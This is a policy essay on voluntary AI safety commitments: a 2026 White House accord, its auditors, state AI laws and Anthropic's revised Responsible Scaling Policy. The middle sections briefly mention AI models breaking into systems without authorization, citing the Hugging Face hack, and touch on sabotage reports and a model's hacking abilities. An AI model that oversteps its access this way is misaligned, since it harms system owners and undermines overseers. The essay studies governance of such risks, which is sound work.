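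Connor Martin helped negotiate binding agreements with companies at CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin points out that the accord's signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The companies used "will" only when they promised to meet regularly to set standards. Martin also thinks the accord is less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

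The December wording is firmer. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "agreed" to hire an auditor and "committed" to minimum standards, although each "will aim" to have its board committee meet. From 1 January 2027, anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are, and any company that cannot name one will have missed the deadline.

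But the auditors may start before there is much to audit. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In early January, a company could truthfully advertise that it had an independent safety auditor, even if the auditor had not examined anything. A hospital manager who read this would probably assume that the auditor had checked the model and found it safe.

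Descriptions of the accord had already started to omit its limits on the day it was signed. Trump called the controls "almost like a constitution", according to the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. But the same headline calls them voluntary, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) uses that word in its first sentence. Someone who followed the news had little reason to think that the companies were now under a legal duty.

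Supporters see the accord as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was a start and not the last thing the companies would do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" but adds that other questions remain open. The dates agreed in December give this view some support, because they made a vague text more specific within ten weeks and without a law.

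Critics mostly object to what the accord leaves out. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues more mildly that self-regulation can work if binding enforcement or federal oversight backs it up, which is close to what Short and Toffel found among factories.

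### Whether the accord displaced a law

Congress did not pass an AI safety law after the accord, but it had not been close to passing one beforehand. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Johnson also said that technological progress had made an earlier House task force's legislative proposals obsolete.

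The accord may have made this inaction easier to defend. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An official who wants to avoid a law can now point to the accord's six signatures. To show that the accord displaced legislation, however, someone would have to find legislators who supported a bill before the accord and dropped it afterwards, preferably citing the accord as their reason.

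Lawmakers were still pressing the administration a week after the signing, when they demanded answers about the separate framework for government testing (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). New York's and Illinois's transparency laws still take effect in January 2027. Microsoft, which is not one of the six signatories, called for compulsory testing in December. The accord could even help people who want a law, because its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps". A legislator could turn the four layers into a bill and ask the six companies which layers they now oppose.

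On this evidence the accord gave a reluctant Congress one more excuse, and probably did not stop a law that was otherwise coming.

### Whether a legal duty avoids the problem

Companies can also satisfy a law symbolically. American civil rights laws banned discrimination without specifying how employers had to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how employers responded by creating visible structures, such as anti-discrimination offices and grievance procedures. These demonstrated an employer's commitment whether or not they changed how it treated its staff.

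The courts then began to rely on these structures. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the existence of such structures as a sign that an employer had not discriminated, so employers had in effect helped to decide what compliance with the law meant.

The same thing could happen under a law that required an "adequate" safety case. Developers would work out a standard format, consultants would sell it, and an overworked regulator might accept any document that followed it. The Nimrod's safety case was compulsory, and its readers still trusted it far too much.

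Still, voluntary and compulsory documents carry this risk in different ways. A company that chooses what to publish can leave out bad news. Suppose five outside groups test a model that has a 50 per cent chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. The chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97.

If the company reports only the tests that went well, it will nearly always have one to report, so a reader learns almost nothing from the announcement. A law can require the company to report all five tests.

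A mandate also means that having a safety case no longer sets a developer apart, so companies will advertise the regulator's acceptance instead. That is a stronger endorsement than any available under a voluntary scheme, and it does more damage if the regulator was wrong. The FDA survey suggests that many people would take acceptance to mean the model has no serious faults.

A mandate therefore reduces the risk only if the authority is competent and willing to use its powers. Such an authority could demand the evidence behind a claim and correct a company that exaggerated. Under a weak authority, the risk would be greater than under a voluntary scheme, because the state's name would be added to documents that nobody had properly checked.

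### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to state the limits next to the claim. METR already lists what it could not see or verify. The evidence on whether such statements work is mixed. A 2015 review in the journal *Health Affairs* concluded, in its title, that mandatory disclaimers on dietary supplements "do not reliably communicate the intended issues". Schwartz and Woloshin had more success when they asked people to choose between two cholesterol drugs, the first shown to prevent heart attacks and the second shown only to lower cholesterol. Without an explanation, 59 per cent chose the first drug. The share rose to 71 per cent when people were told that nobody knew whether the second drug helped patients feel better or live longer.

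The explanation probably helped because it dealt with the choice people had to make. For the water-plant model, a useful statement might be: "Testers checked for one day whether untrained people could use this model to break into a simulated plant. They did not check whether it gives safe medical advice." A hospital manager could act on that, whereas a general warning that testing has limits would be much easier to ignore.

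A government institute could test its wording before using it. It could show managers one of two announcements and ask whether the government had approved the model. If 30 per cent say yes to the usual wording and 20 per cent to the new one, the number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290.

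A survey of 580 managers would cost very little compared with testing a frontier model.

Reviewers can also publish their disagreements. When METR wrote that it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the argument for it, journalists and customers had a specific objection to quote. METR's objections led Anthropic to correct several documents, which is good evidence that publishing disagreements improves what companies write. It is harder to say whether it changes how much readers trust the company.

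Legislators could ban companies from claiming an endorsement they do not have. American securities law has done this since 1933. A company that sells shares to the public must register them with a federal agency, but may not tell investors that registration means the agency has approved the shares or found the company's statements accurate. Companies also file documents that no official approves under the transparency-report laws, so a state could easily add the same rule to those laws. A government institute could write the rule into its testing agreements without any new law. Neither measure would stop a politician or a journalist from exaggerating what a filing or test means.

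Responsible Care changed after its critics published their results. A defender of the programme said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme. He adds that the more successful voluntary programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

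King and Lenox could do that research only because a separate law made every large plant report its emissions, in the same units, whether or not it had joined. To find out whether signatories of the White House accord behave better than other developers, outsiders would need similar data, such as the number of times each company's models broke into systems without authorization. California's incident reports could have supplied some of this data, but the state decided that the Hugging Face hack did not have to be reported.

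## Whether voluntary practice hardens into weak rules or lapses

The chemical industry kept Responsible Care's vague codes for years before replacing them. A voluntary practice that is easy to satisfy can last a long time, especially if a legislature copies it into law, but a company can drop a demanding one as soon as it becomes expensive. Both have happened with AI developers' safety frameworks.

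### From company policies to state laws

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would test its models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as those abilities grew. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar policies. By early 2026, 11 other companies had done so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

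In May 2024, twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had no legal force, at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish frameworks, say which risks they would consider intolerable, and withhold models that posed such risks.

California's legislature then tried to go much further with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter transparency law that New York and Illinois later copied.

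*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine texts call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. CSIS finds that modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the strongest ones failed.

Only one bill in the comparison failed outright, however. Three of the six are law, and Michigan's and Massachusetts's were still pending in June 2026. There is better evidence in what legislators removed from the bills that passed:

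- New York's bill at first prohibited developers from deploying high-risk models, required third-party evaluations and protected whistleblowers. The final text does none of these things.
- California's legislators added compulsory third-party evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and then took them out again. They also dropped a clause under which the attorney general could have proposed covering smaller developers.
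- Illinois kept its compulsory audits.

Most of the deleted provisions would have helped outsiders check a company's work or stop a release. The Seoul signatories had promised to withhold dangerous models, but no state made that promise a legal duty.

### A first rule or a ceiling

On a favourable reading, company practice gave legislators a workable first rule. Legislators saw that developers could write and publish frameworks, so they passed a law within about a year of the SB 1047 veto. Ten months later, Illinois took the same basic structure and added audits. The FAA also wrote an airline rule stricter than its voluntary guidance.

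A less favourable reading is that company practice set a ceiling on what the laws require. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards it. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before California had a law, but the version the governor signed in December was much closer to SB 53. But the same few companies lobbied on all of these bills, and their opposition might have weakened New York's bill even without SB 53. SB 53 probably made it easier to weaken the New York bill, but it did not stop Illinois from going further.

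The state laws let developers choose their own tests, so no test like the eight-hour water-plant trial has become a fixed requirement. But most of the state bills still use the threshold of 10^26 computing operations from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked. More efficient training could produce dangerous models below that threshold.

A federal law could put a much firmer limit on what states can require. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which builds on the same core duties as the state laws but would override state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress had passed it before Illinois acted, Illinois probably could not have required its audits.

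Companies can also draft the law themselves. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic leaked in October, and safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Outsiders could object in time only because of the leak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the bill. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's policy proposals as legislative text. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates such a draft is offering a template, whose weak terms then become the starting point for negotiation.

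### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The main changes appear in the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and in Williams and Freund's comparison with the old text.

| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training and release | No general promise to pause |
| A model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher | Write an "affirmative case" explaining how the company has reduced the risks | No such threshold. The next one is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress |
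| Protection against theft by hostile states | Required at a later threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safety goals | Broad standards for later models, mostly undefined | A published roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular schedule | Every three to six months, including some models in internal use |

Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it looked, because since 2024 a footnote had allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

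Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when one careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when a delay would be hardest to sustain.

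The affirmative case was the closest thing in Anthropic's old policy to a required safety case. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for requiring one, but admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out that the model had reached it. That judgement relied heavily on the survey of 16 employees that METR later criticised. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks after the announcement. However, it had already begun writing sabotage reports without waiting for a model to reach the threshold, and version 3.0 of the policy put its risk reports on a regular schedule. Anthropic now reports on risk more often, but its conclusions are less likely to delay a release.

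### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in the post announcing it. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also done less than it had hoped. Some of the protections it might need later were beyond any single company, and it cited a RAND report that considers the highest level of security against state hackers "currently not possible".

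Its central argument was that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that its models had not reached a threshold, since reaching one could mean costly safeguards or a pause. The company's one-sided follow-up to the employee survey makes this worry credible.

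The argument about competition has some force, but Williams and Freund point out that a pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies the release would not have the same effect. They still came to view the revision fairly favourably, because they would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep.

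In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes outsiders who thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some of them concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

The criticism grew when Anthropic went public in November. On 18 November, the day before its share offering launched, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself considers dangerous, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cite the dropped pause commitments and also accuse the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,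 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories include people who want to stop AI development and people who want to speed it up.

Anthropic announced and explained the February revision in public, so it is unfair to say it was done "quietly." The charge about branding is harder to answer. Williams and Freund, who are sympathetic to the change, say Anthropic let people believe that its promise to pause was binding. Anthropic could benefit from that promise for more than two years without ever having to keep it.

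Anthropic's recommendations go further than its commitments. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. If governments gave those third parties legal powers, this would be an industry-wide safety case mandate. So the developer with the most experience of voluntary safety arguments doubts that voluntary restraint can last. This is good evidence for the compulsion premise when it comes to stopping a release, but much weaker evidence that companies will stop writing safety arguments, since Anthropic now writes more of them.

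### Retreats by other developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. That version dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but Anthropic's footnote about competitors was already public, so OpenAI may have been following its example. Google DeepMind and Meta last updated their frameworks in April 2026, six to eight weeks after Anthropic. They may have copied Anthropic or faced the same pressures.

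Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. But the reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and their finding fits Zhu's count, in which most changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them.

Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments again. Promises that depend on competitors make this worse. Suppose each of five developers has a 90 per cent chance of being willing to keep a practice for another year, independently of the others. If their promises are unconditional, between three and four of them should still be keeping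 it after three years (5 × 0.9^3 ≈ 3.6). If each promises to keep it only while all the others do, the chance that the practice survives at all is

0.9^15 ≈ 0.21.

Conditional promises can still be worth having, because some companies would not make any other kind. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But none of them offered to go first, and according to the Future of Life Institute, all of them would require several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

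Companies sometimes restrict access to a model without having promised to. In April 2026, two months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a limited group of vetted organisations because of its hacking abilities. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled this decision, and that another company might have released the model.

### Which skills survive

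Techniques often outlast the commitments that led companies to develop them. Anthropic built filters to meet its own policy and put them into use in May 2025. They check requests and answers for help with biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 of the policy keeps these filters, and other companies have since built similar ones. The cyber template, the STREAM checklist and METR's scheme for rating claims are public, so people could still use them if every developer stopped publishing safety arguments.

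Published mistakes are useful in the same way. After the policy's first year, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short. For example, some of its tests had left out basic ways to bring out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts. Any evaluator can learn from that. Anthropic had also completed one round of tests three days late, and responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. It said this would prevent rushed, poor-quality tests, but the change also made the commitment easier to meet.

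Some trained reviewers will remain for a while after training stops. A team of 20 that loses a quarter of its members each year and trains nobody new will have about 8 left after three years (20 × 0.75^3 ≈ 8.4). Those who leave may take their skills to another company or a regulator, if either is hiring. Those who stay will fall behind on new models, a risk that AISI's testers briefly faced.

Practices that a company keeps private are the easiest to lose. If staff know from experience which internal results should delay a release but have never written this down, the knowledge is lost when the team breaks up. Anthropic's old policy never led to a public pause, so nobody outside the company learnt how a developer decides to pause or what evidence would let it resume.

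### Designs against both dangers

An expiry date stops a weak rule from lasting by default, but it can also end a good one. Legislators could reduce that risk by putting expiry dates on limits and exemptions rather than duties. Under the three-year limit in the Great American AI Act draft, for example, states would get their powers back unless Congress voted again. Three years is still a long time in this field. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy in the 32 months to May 2026.

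A notice period would be more useful for voluntary promises. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy as late as the day it takes effect. If it had to give six months' notice before weakening a commitment, critics could object, other developers could say whether they would match the old commitment, and legislators would have some time to respond.

Scheduled revision works best if the next step is already in the law. Most of the texts that CSIS compared require companies to review their frameworks regularly, but CSIS warns that these reviews do not replace updating the rules themselves. Illinois's law already includes a stricter stage, with audits compulsory from 2028. The state could add another, for example by requiring a written safety argument from 2030 unless a public body reports that the methods are not ready. Opponents would then have to argue for delay, and supporters would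 not have to win a new vote.

Publishing methods helps protect voluntary practice against lapses, but it can also entrench those methods because people copy them. If the water-plant company publishes its eight-hour trial, it should list the trial's known weaknesses and say what result would make it switch to a longer one.

Conditional promises need someone to judge whether the condition holds. The Future of Life Institute complains that the companies' calls for a pause do not define what would start one, what would end it or who would decide. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a clear lead. It could give that decision to an outside body such as METR, which has already examined internal models at four developers.

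Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also commit to minimum levels of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a commitment costs far less than a pause, so the company would have less reason to abandon it under pressure. It would also keep people in practice at finding hazards and testing safety arguments, even if the company later weakened its promises to act on what they found.
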